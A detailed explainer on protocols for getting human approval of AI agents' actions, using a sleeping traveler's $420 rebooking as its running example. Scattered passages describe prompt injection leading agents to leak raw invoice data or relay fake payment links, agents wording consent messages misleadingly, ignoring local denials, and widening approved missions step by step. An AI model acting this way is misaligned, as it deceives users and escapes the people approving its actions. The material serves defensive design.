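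CIBA's defense is the user code, a secret separate from the user's password that she knows and the server can check. The client asks her for the code at the start of every exchange and sends it with the request. If the code is missing or wrong, the server can reject the request without contacting her phone. The client is not allowed to store the code.

A customer at a bank counter can type in the user code. The traveler's agent can't ask for a code at 03:10, for the same reason it can't ask about the seat, and it isn't allowed to store one from Monday. If the airline required user codes from every client, no agent without an interface could use backchannel approval there.

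Fernandez and colleagues make user codes optional for servers. They say a server that uses codes should still exempt clients that have already established a secure session with the user, and clients that don't identify her by something fixed like a phone number. An agent that presents Monday's ID token as its hint has a good claim to an exemption. The token also gives fair protection by itself, because the server can check that it issued the token to this client, and a stranger who knows only her email address has no such token.

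None of this stops the user's own agent from sending request after request if a bug or a prompt injection causes it to. The server should limit how many prompts it sends to one person, and the agent's host should enforce the rule against retrying after a refusal, but the specification includes neither measure.

A second safeguard, the binding message, also loses much of its value. Fernandez and colleagues designed it as a short code that appears on both a shop terminal and the shopper's phone, so that she can check that the prompt belongs to that terminal. The traveler has no second screen to compare it with. Auth0's *User Authentication with CIBA* makes the message mandatory and allows up to 64 characters, which is enough for a flight number and a price. The message can then describe the purchase, but it is useful only if the description is true.

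### Approval in the middle of a task

Kasselman and colleagues doubt that CIBA suits mid-task confirmations because it "only accounts for client initiation". The flight example suggests that the problem is narrower than it sounds. The agent is the client, so it can start a CIBA exchange as soon as the airline rejects its purchase for lack of permission. The protocol works the same way at the start of a run and halfway through.

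The objection is stronger when some other program detects that the user has to approve something. Suppose the traveler's agent has handed the hotel search to a specialist agent, and the hotel requires her confirmation for a nonrefundable rate. The hotel's booking server can't start a CIBA exchange, because only a client can. The specialist agent may not be registered with any authorization server that can contact her. So the booking server has to return an error, and each program in the chain has to pass it back until it reaches one that can send the request. CIBA doesn't define that error or its contents, so the developers of each pair of programs have to agree on their own version.

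A draft that an individual submitted to the IETF (2026) in June defines a "transaction authorization challenge", which asks for approval of one specific transaction. The approver can be someone other than the user behind the original access token. Approval produces an ordinary access token, so services can check it with their existing software. The challenge could give the programs in the hotel example a common format for the missing error, though the proposal is at a very early stage.

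### Approvals that take days

CIBA requests at Auth0 expire after at most 72 hours. Approvals inside companies can take longer, and they often come from a manager or system owner rather than the user. In June 2026 the OpenID Foundation announced that its AuthZEN working group had adopted two drafts that deal with such cases.

AuthZEN already has a standard way for a program to ask a policy server whether someone may perform an action, and to get back "allow" or "deny". The first new draft, McGuinness (2026), in *AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile*, adds a denial that somebody could lift. The Foundation's announcement gives the example of an agent that pays vendors. When it attempts a transfer above a set limit, the policy server refuses but indicates that the agent can request approval. McGuinness works through a longer case, in which an AI assistant is preparing a contract renewal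 report for its user, Alice:

1. At 15:00 on May 12, the assistant tries to search the customer database. The policy server denies this, and marks the denial as one that the assistant can appeal until 15:10.
2. The assistant's software submits an access request that states the reason, the user and the agent acting for her. It receives a task handle, which is an identifier with an address for checking the status.
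3. It saves the handle and goes on with other work.
4. At 17:30 the assistant's owner approves. A callback reports this, and the software then fetches the official result.
5. At 17:31 the software asks the policy server the original question again, with the approval attached. This time the server allows the search.

Step 5 is the main difference from CIBA, where an approval leads directly to a token. Under McGuinness's draft, the policy server treats an approval as one more fact and decides again under current rules, so an approval never grants access by itself. If Alice had lost her access to the database at 16:00, the server could still refuse at 17:31.

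A second refusal can include a reason and a next step. If the approval has expired, the agent should submit a new request. If the new permission isn't active yet, it should retry later. If policy now forbids the search, it should do nothing, because asking someone again would be pointless. CIBA's bare "access_denied" gives an agent much less information.

The draft also makes waiting easier. The task handle survives a crash, and a different process can pick it up by proving that it is authorized for the same task. A server can offer a cancellation address, which would have solved the problem of the reinstated flight. The recommended polling interval starts at several seconds and grows to at most a minute. If the interval doubles each time, a fifty-minute wait takes fewer than 60 polls, compared with 600 under CIBA. The software must not treat a request as approved if it can't determine the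 status or gets one it doesn't recognize.

The second draft, COAZ, deals with an earlier step. *Getting Cozy with COAZ* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026), written by the working group's co-chairs, describes it as a framework for mapping operations in any API or protocol to AuthZEN checks. Its first target is tools that agents reach through MCP. When an agent calls a tool, a gateway can use COAZ to determine which check to request from the policy server. COAZ doesn't ask anyone for approval, but a check it sets up may end in a denial that the agent can appeal.

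An AuthZEN approval doesn't necessarily mean that a person consented. The decision can come from a manager, a set of rules, a risk score or another language model, and McGuinness explicitly allows requests that no human ever sees. Agents may run into so many denials, he argues, that sending each one to a person would overwhelm the reviewers and make the system unusable. His remedies include automatic approval for low-risk requests, decisions on whole batches, and broad approvals that cover later requests of the same kind. In Alice's case, the assistant was refused one search and then received a week's access to every tool for the customer database. This reduces the reviewers' work, but nobody is asked about most of what the assistant does that week.

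McGuinness's draft doesn't cover how an approver learns that a request is waiting. He left this out deliberately because companies already have their own systems for it. An airline could use the draft to keep track of the $420 request, but it would still need CIBA, or something like it, to ring the traveler's phone and wake her before four o'clock.

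## Reaching the person when the agent has no channel to them

Backchannel approval requires the airline's authorization server to have a way to contact the traveler. If it has none, because she never enrolled her phone or because the airline doesn't support CIBA, the server can still request her approval on a web page, but someone has to direct her there. Only the agent has the link, and at 03:10 it has no way to show it to her.

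### The device authorization grant

OAuth has had a method for devices without a usable browser or keyboard since 2019, when Denniss, Bradley and colleagues published the device authorization grant as RFC 8628. With it, a person can connect a television app to her account by using her phone:

1. The app sends the authorization server its identifier and the scopes it wants.
2. The server returns a long device code, which the app keeps, and a short user code. It also sends a web address, an expiry time and a polling interval.
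3. The television shows the address and the short code.
4. The user opens the address on her phone, types the code, logs in and approves.
5. The app has been polling with the device code in the meantime, and its next poll returns an access token.

The polling responses are the same as in CIBA, but here the server can't identify the user until someone types the code. The user therefore doesn't need an enrolled phone, but an attacker can start a request and trick someone else into typing the code.

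An agent can use the device grant unchanged if a person is watching its output. A coding agent on a remote server, for example, can print the code in the developer's terminal. The traveler's agent gets stuck at step 3. It could email her the code, but an unexpected email with a link and a login code looks like phishing, so she would be right to ignore it.

*AAuth* (White, 2025) adapts the grant to agents by removing the short code. The agent authenticates itself and sends the scopes it wants, along with a plain-language reason. It receives a request code, which lasts 600 seconds in the draft's example. The authorization server fetches a description of each scope from the service concerned, shows the user these descriptions next to the agent's reason, word for word, and asks for a decision. The agent can poll for the token or hold a connection open and receive it as soon as the user approves.

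The agent no longer needs a screen, but the server now has to find the user, and White doesn't specify how. The request has no field that identifies the user, so the server must already know which person the agent acts for. The draft is close to CIBA without the method of contact. It expired in November 2025 and is unrelated to the newer protocol of the same name described below.

### URL-mode elicitation

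The November 2025 version of the MCP specification added a URL mode to elicitation, which lets a tool's server prompt the user. The server sends the host application a web address instead of a form, with a message explaining why the user should open it. The host shows her the full address and, if she agrees, opens the page in a browser whose contents neither the host nor the model can read. The reply "accept" means only that she agreed to visit the page. The server detects through the page whether she finished, and it can then notify the host.

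The specification forbids servers from using forms to ask for passwords, access tokens or payment details. A form answer passes through the host on its way to the server, so the host may save it in a log or add it to the model's context, where a prompt injection could get the model to send it somewhere else. A leaked card number works until the bank replaces the card, unlike the six-digit code in Besozzi's design, which is useless soon after the user types it. With URL mode, the card number goes from the traveler's browser to the payment page, and the agent only needs confirmation that the payment went through.

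This protects the secret better than the decision, because an agent can still send her to the page at a bad moment or give a misleading reason for the visit. An attacker could also start a request and forward the link to her, so the specification requires the server to check that the person who opens the page is the one using the agent.

URL mode still needs a host application with a live screen, so it doesn't help at 03:10.

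### AAuth and the person server

Hardt (2026), in *AAuth Protocol*, proposes giving each user a server that can deliver such links for her agents. He argues that agents discover services while they work and need decisions long after the user set them in motion, which OAuth's preregistered clients never had to do. AAuth is a separate protocol from OAuth, with these roles:

| Role | What it does | In the flight example |
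| --- | --- | --- |
| Person | Answers for the agent's actions | The traveler |
| Agent | Signs every request with its own key | The program watching her trip |
| Agent provider | Issues the agent's identity | The company that runs the agent |
| Resource | Holds the data or service | The airline's booking system |
| Person server | Represents the person, asks her for decisions and records them | A service she chose, with an app on her phone |
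| Access server (optional) | Applies the resource's own policy | A policy server that the airline runs |

Suppose the airline supports AAuth but wants the traveler to confirm the $420 payment on its own page. The exchange then has six steps:

1. The agent sends a signed request for the seat. In a header, it declares the capability "interaction", which means that it can get a user to a web page, either directly or through her person server. Without the header, the airline must not assume that it can.
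2. The airline answers with HTTP status 202, which means that it has accepted the request but not finished it. The response contains the address of the confirmation page, a short interaction code, and a pending URL where the agent can check the outcome.
3. The agent sends the page's address and the code to the person server's interaction endpoint. It can add a description and the longest time the server should spend on the attempt.
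4. The person server notifies her through a channel it already has, such as its app, and gives the agent a second pending URL.
5. She opens the airline's page, logs in, and confirms or refuses.
6. The agent polls the airline's pending URL. The result is 200 if she approved, 403 if she refused or left halfway through, and 408 if time ran out.

The agent now has two pending URLs, one from the person server and one from the airline. The person server can report that she is "interacting", which means the agent should stop prompting her, but it can't report whether she confirmed the payment, because she does that on the airline's page. Hardt therefore requires the agent to rely on the airline's pending URL for the outcome. An agent that mistook the person server's last message for approval could tell her in the morning that it had bought a seat when it hadn't.

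The airline can also leave it to the person server to get the traveler's consent. The airline then gives the agent a resource token, a signed statement of the access the agent needs. The agent takes this to the person server, which asks the traveler and, if she agrees, issues a token that the airline accepts. She can answer by tapping a notification, without visiting the airline's page.

A resource token should last no more than five minutes, so one issued at 03:10 will have expired by the time she approves at 03:31. In Hardt's proposal, the agent then fetches a new token and resubmits the request, and the person server applies the decision it has already recorded. His main text recommends that the server remember decisions by resource and scope, within an approved task or "mission". If the server compares only resource and scope, her approval of a $420 seat could also cover a resubmitted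 request for a $1,400 one.

### The interaction and permission endpoints

The interaction endpoint also accepts plain questions. The agent might ask whether the traveler would take a refundable fare, and the person server would return her answer as text. The permission endpoint is for actions that no outside service controls, such as writing a file or running a local tool.

| | Interaction endpoint | Permission endpoint |
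| --- | --- | --- |
| What the agent sends | A link and code from a service, a payment to approve, or a question | The name of an action, optionally with a description and its parameters |
| Example | Confirm the $420 payment on the airline's page | Overwrite a spreadsheet on the user's laptop |
| Answer | The status of the relay, or the user's reply to a question | "granted" or "denied" |
| If the agent ignores a refusal | The service still withholds access, except after a plain question | AAuth has no means of stopping it |

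The last row shows the most important difference. An agent must not proceed after "denied", but it could save the spreadsheet anyway, because the laptop never checks with the person server. When discussing lists of preapproved tools, Hardt acknowledges that tool use is local to the agent and that the only hard control AAuth offers is the token for a remote service. The permission endpoint is still useful because it lets an agent without a screen ask about local actions. The host application has to enforce the answer, as it does when the question appears in its own window.

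### Interaction unavailable and user unreachable

The person server may have no channel to the user either. AAuth has two errors for this, and they call for different behavior.

"interaction_unavailable" means the person server can't relay a link, but the airline's request remains open. The agent is then supposed to show the user the link by opening a browser or displaying the address and code. "user_unreachable" means the person server has no channel to the user and the agent hasn't declared that it can reach her, so the request ends.

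An agent with a chat window can easily recover from the first error. The traveler's agent can't do much about either error at 03:10, but after "interaction_unavailable" it should save the link in case she appears before it expires. It should also declare only the capabilities it has. If it declares "interaction" when it has no way to reach her, it may receive a link it can't deliver instead of a clear refusal that would let it move on.

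Neither error covers a user who is asleep when the notification reaches her phone and whose request eventually expires. The agent's record should distinguish an expired request from either error. Otherwise, she may read at 07:00 that she ignored a question that never reached her.

### Clarification chat

With AAuth, the traveler can ask the agent why it wants access before she approves or refuses. Say the agent is comparing later flights and requests permission to read and change her calendar. She looks at the request on her person server's page and types, "Why do you need write access to my calendar?" The server passes her question to the agent, which has 120 seconds to respond in Hardt's example. It has three options:

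- **Explain.** The agent replies that it wants to add the new flight once she has picked one. The person server shows her the reply, and she can approve, refuse or ask something else.
- **Narrow the request.** The agent goes back to the calendar service, gets a new resource token for reading only, and submits that in place of the old one. The person server checks that the token comes from the same service and concerns the same person and the same agent key. It then shows her the updated request.
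- **Withdraw.** The agent cancels the pending request, and the person server tells her that it has done so.

The person server must limit the number of rounds, and Hardt recommends a maximum of five. That seems about right, since an agent that hasn't justified itself after five answers probably won't, and a user who is tired of asking may give in.

The second option is the most useful because under CIBA she would have to refuse the whole request and hope that the agent came back with a smaller one. But the listed checks don't require the new request to be smaller, so an agent could answer her question by asking for more. She would be protected only if the person server made the change obvious.

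The explanation is also just the agent's own account. The person server has to label it as such, but a well-worded false reason may still persuade the person. The chat only works if the agent is running. An agent that polls once a minute could lose half of its 120 seconds before it receives the question, and one that shuts down while it waits shouldn't declare that it supports clarification.

### A question from further down the chain

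CIBA left the hotel's question about a nonrefundable rate with no standard way back to the traveler. AAuth handles this by treating a service that calls another service as an agent itself, so the specialist agent that searches for hotels follows the same rules as the agent that called it:

1. The specialist gets a resource token from the hotel and takes it to the traveler's person server. It knows which server that is because the token it received from her agent names it.
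2. The person server needs her decision, so it answers the specialist with a 202, a link and a code.
3. The specialist answers her agent with a 202 of its own, containing its own link, code and pending URL.
4. Her agent asks the person server to relay the specialist's link. She opens it, and the specialist's page redirects her to the person server, where she logs in and decides.
5. If she approves, the specialist collects a token from the person server and books the room.
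6. Her agent finds the result at the specialist's pending URL.

In a longer chain, each service in between repeats step 3. It only has to interpret the response from the service it called and return a similar one to its caller. Neither the hotel nor the specialist needs the traveler's phone number. Hardt says that GNAP, a newer IETF alternative to OAuth, has no way to pass such a request back through several services, and he gives this as one reason for not building on it.

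The route in step 4 is roundabout because the person server sends her to the specialist's page, which sends her straight back. Hardt also lets the server that hosts a consent page get the person's decision through its own channel, so the person server could notify her directly at step 2. The specialist would then get its token at the next poll.

A person has less time to answer a request that comes through a chain of agents than a single request. The specialist uses a token that the traveler's agent presented, and that token lasts an hour at most. If it expires before the traveler answers, the pending request expires too, and the specialist must start over with a newer token from her agent. An approval at 03:31 would probably arrive in time, but one at 07:00 would not.

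### Codes for requests the person didn't start

An attacker can also exploit a link that anyone can forward. He starts a request with his own agent, receives a link and a code, and sends them to the traveler in a message such as "Your flight was cancelled. Confirm your new seat here." The link opens a real page on her own person server, where she logs in. If she approves the request, the attacker's agent gets access to her account. Checking the web address wouldn't protect her, because the address is correct.

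Hardt's basic defense is to show her the whole request, including the agent's identity, the service and the scopes, so that she can recognize a request she didn't start. This works better for a person at a desk than for one who has just woken up and is expecting trouble with her flight. The stronger defense is to avoid forwarded links by having the person server contact her through its own app, so that an attacker can't supply the link.

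It also helps that each agent belongs to exactly one person, a rule Hardt introduces mainly for accountability. The person server must not let a second person claim an agent, so an attacker can't use one that the server has already tied to him. He needs a new agent, and the person server should clearly present a first request from an unknown agent as a new enrollment. If the traveler has used the same agent for months, a screen asking her to add another should make her suspicious.

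The code only connects her browser session to the pending request, and the person server must authenticate her before it records a decision. The agent sees every code it relays, so if the code were enough to approve a request, the agent could approve its own.

An attacker might also know the address of a pending request and try to guess its code. Codes have at least eight characters from a set of 32, which gives about 1.1 trillion possibilities, and each works only once. The server must end the request after a small number of wrong guesses. With five guesses, the attacker's chance would be about 1 in 220 billion, so he would be more likely to succeed by sending the user a convincing message.

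These defenses are weaker when the airline runs its own confirmation page and no person server is involved, since the airline then has to show the traveler enough context and check who she is. Relaying also carries a risk. An agent compromised by prompt injection could ask the person server to relay a link to a fake payment page, which would then reach the traveler through an app she trusts. Hardt requires servers to treat all such input as untrusted and to clean it before display. Cleaning stops malicious code in the text, but it can't establish that the page behind a link is legitimate.

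### One server that sees everything

With a person server, the traveler would set up one channel instead of enrolling her phone with each service, and every service that supports AAuth could reach her through it. She could also look up what her agents asked for in one place. The person server should give each service a different identifier for her, which makes it harder for the services to learn more about her by comparing records.

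The person server, however, receives the details of every authorization request it handles, including the service, the scopes and any task description the user approved. Its operator could probably use a few months of those requests to work out where the user travels, which bank they use and which doctor they see. A break-in could affect all the agents the server manages. If attackers stole its signing key, they could impersonate its users at every service that accepts the key.

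Hardt acknowledges the concentration and gives several mitigations. The person chooses the server and can move to another at any time. The server can also leave logins or policy decisions to other providers that the person selects.

The rest of the design doesn't fully deliver the second of these. A service recognizes a person by her identifier and the address of the person server that issued it, and it must not match identifiers from different servers. If she moves to another person server, a service won't recognize her unless it has its own way to reconnect her account. Hardt objects to this kind of lock-in with agent providers. Someone who runs a person server under her own domain name could change the software and keep the address, but most travelers won't run their own server.

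A small self-hosted server would also spread the risk, and Hardt describes a minimal version for one person. It can send her a notification to prompt her about its own decisions. But the server can't relay a link from the airline because it leaves out the interaction endpoint, which is optional in AAuth. Her agent would have to show her the link itself, which it can't do at 03:10.

A person server can also pass decisions to another program instead of asking a person, including to an AI agent that applies an organization's policy. Hardt expects more of this as AI judgment improves. So an agent that receives "granted" can't assume that its user saw the request.

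### Standing and implementations

AAuth is an individual Internet-Draft, meaning no IETF working group has adopted it. Hardt intends it for the standards track, but it has no formal standing in the IETF's process. He submitted the first version on April 2, 2026, under an earlier document name. The protocol has changed quickly, with versions 06 and 07 posted on the same day in June. Version 11 was posted on September 25 and expires on March 29, 2027. That version introduced the token that identifies the person to a service, renamed an endpoint that every person server must have, and reworked how tokens are revoked, so software written for version 10 probably needs substantial changes.

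Hardt lists four implementations, in TypeScript, .NET, Python and Java, and rates all of them "exploratory". The TypeScript one comes from his organization, Hellō, and the Python and Java ones share a contact. The .NET version includes consent that arrives later. In none of the four entries does he mention relaying links through the interaction endpoint, the permission endpoint or clarification chat, the parts an agent without a screen needs most.

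## What the person is shown and what the approval covers

At 03:31 the traveler decides whether to approve the $420 seat based on a few lines on her phone. At her desk she could have checked the price on the airline's website and compared other flights. Half asleep, she'll probably rely on the message alone, which the agent requesting the approval may have written. Even if the message is accurate, her approval may permit more than it describes.

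### Who wrote the message

AAuth, the protocol built around a person server, separates the text on a consent screen by its source. Resource-asserted content comes from the service the agent wants to access, here the airline, and includes the airline's name, logo and descriptions of its scopes. Agent-asserted content includes the agent's reason for the request, its answers to the user's questions, and the device it claims to run on. Hardt points out that the agent chooses these words and "gains from being believed".

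The person server must make the two kinds of text look different and attribute the agent's text to the agent. It must not base a decision on the agent's text alone if the airline has described the same operation. When a program decides in place of a person, the server must pass on the same distinction in a form the program can use.

On a screen that follows these rules, the airline's description, "Buy and change tickets", might appear next to its logo. Below it, under the heading "Your agent's explanation", the traveler might read, "Your flight was cancelled. I'd like to hold a replacement seat." She may notice that the agent mentions only holding a seat while the airline's description includes buying one, because she can see both texts and knows who wrote each.

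The person server must remove malicious code from the agent's text, but this doesn't help with the sentence about holding a seat, which contains no such code. According to Hardt, clean text can still mislead if the agent describes the access differently from the service, understates what an operation touches, or gives a purpose that the service's own description contradicts. His remedy is therefore attribution rather than filtering.

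Attributing each description to its source helps the traveler only if the airline's description is specific enough to contradict the agent's. The airline publishes scope descriptions as metadata for all its customers, so they describe a kind of access rather than a particular purchase. If the price appears only in the agent's text, the traveler has nothing to check it against. The airline can supply more detail in the resource token or in a document with its own display section, which Hardt leaves to a companion draft. No service describes a local action such as overwriting a spreadsheet, so the person server can show only what the agent submitted.

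The airline isn't neutral either, because it gains from the sale. It could describe a nonrefundable fare as its best price. Knowing who wrote a claim helps the traveler judge it, but the claim could still be false.

### Three messages for one seat

The agent's request could reach her phone in three forms.

When the request gives only a scope name, the phone shows "Your travel agent wants to make purchases." The message is true, but approving it lets the agent make any purchase from the airline until the token expires.

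With a **binding message**, the phone shows "Buy a seat on flight EX 218, Thu 09:40, for $420?" This is much more useful to read, though binding messages were designed for matching codes on two screens. In the working group that developed CIBA, Connotte (2016), in *Added text to section 7 of authentication draft*, described them as plain text supplied by the client. In a later thread, *OP generated binding_message* (2016), a participant objected that putting transaction details in the field sounded like an abuse of it. He thought the login server should write the message and name the party asking, because a client that controls the text on the phone can mount "confused user attacks". CIBA still lets the client write the message. The objection is stronger for agents, because the person reading a misled agent's message may have no other information, unlike a customer standing at a dishonest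 shop's till.

The server also doesn't interpret the sentence. If the traveler approves, it issues a token for the requested scope, the same token it would have issued if she had been shown only the scope name. The agent therefore isn't limited to the plan described in the message.

**Structured details.** Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, published as RFC 9396, add a field called "authorization_details" to OAuth requests. They argue that scopes are enough for "read access to the profile" but can't express "transfer 45 euros to Merchant A". The field holds one or more objects, each with a type that determines what else it may contain. The airline would have to define a type for rebookings. A request might then look like this:

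```
{
  "type": "https://air.example/rebooking",
  "actions": ["purchase"],
  "payee": "Example Air",
  "amount": {"currency": "USD", "value": "420.00"},
  "flight": "EX 218, Thursday 09:40",
  "offer_expires": "04:00"
}
```

The agent can send these values in a backchannel request, and the authorization server prompts the traveler to approve them. If she does, the server attaches the values to the access token or returns them when the booking system looks up the token. The booking system can then compare each purchase with what she approved.

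The agent still fills in the values, but it gains little by entering false ones. If it enters $42 to get an easy approval, the booking system will reject a purchase at $420. The server must also refuse any object with an unknown type or unknown fields, so an agent can't add a persuasive "reason" unless the airline's type includes a field for one.

The three forms differ in which later changes they let through:

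| Change after she approves | Bare scope | Binding message | Structured details |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The price rises to $1,400 | Goes through | Goes through, contrary to the message | Rejected |
| The agent buys a different flight for $420 | Goes through | Goes through, contrary to the message | Rejected |
| The airline's site sells her a partner's hotel room | Goes through | Goes through, contrary to the message | Rejected |
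| The agent buys after 04:00 | Goes through while the token is valid | The same, since the message gives no deadline | Rejected |
| The fare becomes nonrefundable | Goes through | Goes through | Goes through, because the type has no field for it |
| The agent buys a second identical seat | Goes through | Goes through, contrary to the message | Depends on whether the airline treats the approval as used up |

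The last column assumes that the booking system checks every field. Lodderstedt and colleagues let whoever defines the type decide what its fields mean, so the protection depends on how well the type is defined.

#### Where structured details can still go wrong

The standard lets each deployment decide how the details appear on the consent screen. A server could correctly enforce the $420 limit without ever showing it to the traveler, if the screen displayed only "Approve rebooking?"

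The agent can also undo the restriction by requesting a broad scope alongside the details. The server has to combine the two and show the user the result, but how they interact depends on the service. Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend that each service use only one of them. With CIBA, the agent should therefore request only the mandatory "openid" scope alongside the details.

Lists of permissions can be broader than they look. If one object contains the actions "read" and "change" and the data types "flights" and "hotels", it permits all four combinations. An agent that needs to change flights but only read hotel bookings has to send two objects. Someone glancing at those four words on a phone probably won't notice whether they permit every combination.

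There is also no standard way to decide whether a new request falls within one the person already approved. If the fare drops from $420 to $400 before the agent buys the seat, most people would be happy to pay less without another prompt, but a server that requires an exact match would reject the purchase. If the server treats $420 as a maximum, it still needs a rule that the approval doesn't cover a cheaper flight five hours later. The airline has to write these rules for its own type of request.

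### The European payment rule

European law already ties some approvals to specific values. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) calls this dynamic linking. When a bank or other payment provider authenticates a customer for a remote electronic payment, it must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and generate an authentication code specific to both. Any change to either one invalidates the code, and the provider may accept it only once. The Commission's stated reason is the higher risk of fraud in remote payments.

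If the traveler pays from a European bank account, her bank would have to tell her both the amount and the airline's name. A code she generated for $420 wouldn't work for $1,400, for another company or for a second seat. The bank also has to protect the displayed information from tampering, which a CIBA binding message doesn't do by itself. If she generates the code on a device that also runs other software, such as a phone running the agent, the bank must reduce the risk from that device being compromised, for example with a separate secure environment.

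The rule doesn't cover what she is buying. If the agent switched to a midnight flight with the same airline at the same price, the code would still be valid. Structured details could catch that change, so the two protections work well together.

The regulation also covers payments grouped into a batch. The agent could ask her to approve the $420 seat and a $190 hotel room together, and the code would be specific to the $610 total and the two payees. She would see the full cost before committing to any of it. But the batch rule, read literally, might leave the code valid if $500 went to the hotel and $110 to the airline, because the total and the payees would be unchanged.

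Banks don't always have to ask. They may skip authentication for payees on a list of trusted beneficiaries that the customer has set up, and the exemption has no maximum amount. If she has put the airline on her list, the bank may let a $1,400 payment through without a new code. Repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee need authentication only when the customer sets up, changes or starts the series. (Payment mandates, which let an agent pay within limits set beforehand, belong with advance consent.)

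The consolidated text of September 2023 keeps the dynamic-linking article's original wording. Its legal basis is the EU's second Payment Services Directive, specifically Article 97(2) according to the EBA, the EU's banking authority. A replacement, the new Payment Services Regulation, is close to adoption. Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) reports that the Council adopted its position on October 29, 2026. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) reports that Parliament's vote is provisionally scheduled for December 14 and that most of the new rules would apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force. The present rule should therefore stay in use until at least late 2028.

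### A permitted step that completes a forbidden workflow

An approval request can describe the pending action accurately and still leave out why the user would refuse it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor "summary totals only". A prompt injection in a vendor's note gets the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains the data the user wanted to withhold.

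Structured details wouldn't help here, since the tool, file and recipient would all be correct. The reviewer needs to know what went into the file. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. They distinguish it from a local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, which the reviewer can spot in the request itself.

Their proposed interface, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, follows four principles:

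- It quotes the user's original restriction word for word.
- It shows the exact tool, file and recipient from a trusted record of events. An agent can execute something other than the action a person approved, so the system checks again if the arguments change after review.
- It puts the pending action and the relevant history into one statement of the consequence.
- It links that statement to the recorded events behind it and shows any gaps in the evidence.

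In the invoice example, the consequence statement begins "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and adds that the proposed action would send it to the auditor. It doesn't call the action a violation, because the reviewer decides that. The phrase "contains copies of raw invoice rows" would be clearer, because a file containing only totals is also built from raw invoice rows.

#### The user study

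Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. Each participant did two practice trials and then made 12 decisions on an agent's requests, half of which violated the user's instructions. The scenarios covered email and calendars, cloud documents, and procurement, with workflows of up to 12 steps.

| Interface | What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
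| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | Also the tool's actual arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | Also the user's instructions and a full event log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Consent Ledger | The facts in the log, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

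Participants with the conventional prompt approved more than half of the unsafe requests. Giving reviewers the full log was associated with a drop of 22.5 percentage points in that approval rate, and organizing the same facts around the consequence was associated with a further drop of 8.3 points. The amount of information therefore seems to have mattered more than its arrangement.

The evidence for the arrangement is weak. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log. The 95% credible interval runs from a decrease of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the ledger may have made no difference or even slightly increased unsafe approvals. The estimates for comprehension and legitimate approvals are similarly uncertain. The evidence that the ledger saved time is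 a little clearer, with an estimated saving of 5.4 seconds and an interval from 0.1 to 11.0.

The ledger didn't help with violations that depended on several linked steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 such requests with each interface. One sentence may be too short to explain a file that passed through several others. This group of requests is small, but the ledger was meant for such cases.

The study's conditions were also easier than the traveler's in several ways. Half of the requests were malicious, which probably kept participants alert, whereas in ordinary use bad requests are rare and people develop approval fatigue. Every consequence statement was correct, so the study didn't test whether people would catch a wrong one. Participants with the ledger took a median of 33 seconds and still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Someone woken at 03:31 and reading the same evidence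 on a small phone screen might well do worse, although no participant was in that position.

#### The monitor behind the interface

The ledger requires software that can identify the consequence of an action. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built records the agent's actual tool calls and tracks which files came from which others. When the agent writes a new file, the monitor treats it as if it may contain anything from the files the agent has read. Before a consequential action, the monitor returns one of three results: allowed, violation or unknown. "Unknown" means that the record is incomplete. A gate can block the action if the result is either "violation" or "unknown".

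The evaluation of the monitor involved no human reviewers. It used 24 pairs of attack and benign scenarios and two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. In 120 malicious runs for each model, the gate cut the number of runs with an executed violation from 52 to 6 for Llama and from 58 to 7 for Qwen. With the gate, each model also completed 4 fewer of its 120 benign runs. In a separate test, the monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed 7 and returned "unknown" for 6. It raised false alerts on 5 of 120 benign cases.

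These results are stronger than those of the user study, but they depend on a complete record. When Hossain and colleagues removed part of the record, detection of cumulative violations fell from 86.2% to 63.8%, and blocking the unknown cases reduced completion of benign tasks to 76.7%. The traveler's agent hands its hotel search to another company's agent, whose tool calls are probably missing from her monitor's record. The monitor could at least report to her that it has no record of what the other agent did.

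Detection also fell to 75.0% against attacks adapted to the monitor. The attacks came from scripts prepared in advance, so an attacker who could keep adjusting might do better. Current agents are far more capable than the two models tested and may combine steps in ways the 24 scenarios don't include.

The monitor did especially poorly without the user's own restriction to compare against, detecting only 37.5% of cumulative violations. Generic warnings about sensitive actions are therefore a weak substitute for showing the reviewer her original request.

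### Small approvals that add up

Even without an attack, a user can approve every step and still reach an outcome she would have refused. Suppose the traveler approves the $420 seat. The agent then proposes a checked bag for $60, a hotel near the airport for $190 and a rental car for $80. Each addition seems reasonable given what she has already bought. With the seat, they cost $750, and if the agent had given her that figure at the start, she might have stayed home.

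AAuth makes this easy because an agent can propose an update to an approved task, or mission, and an update may broaden the work. Hardt describes an agent that gets easy approval for a modest mission and then expands it in steps small enough for the person to wave through. She has authorized every step, but has gradually lost her sense of the whole. He recommends that the person server show the accumulated picture with each new request, meaning the approved description and all the updates already accepted. For the rental car, her phone might show:

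> Add a rental car for $80? You have already approved $670 for this trip. New total: $750.

This is better than "Add a rental car for $80?", but it comes late. Refusing the car won't bring back the $670, and without a car she may have trouble getting to the hotel she has just paid for. The agent should also estimate the full cost before the first purchase, when she can still refuse without losing money. The estimate would be the agent's own claim, but the person server could keep it and show it next to the running total, so she would notice if the agent had first estimated $450.

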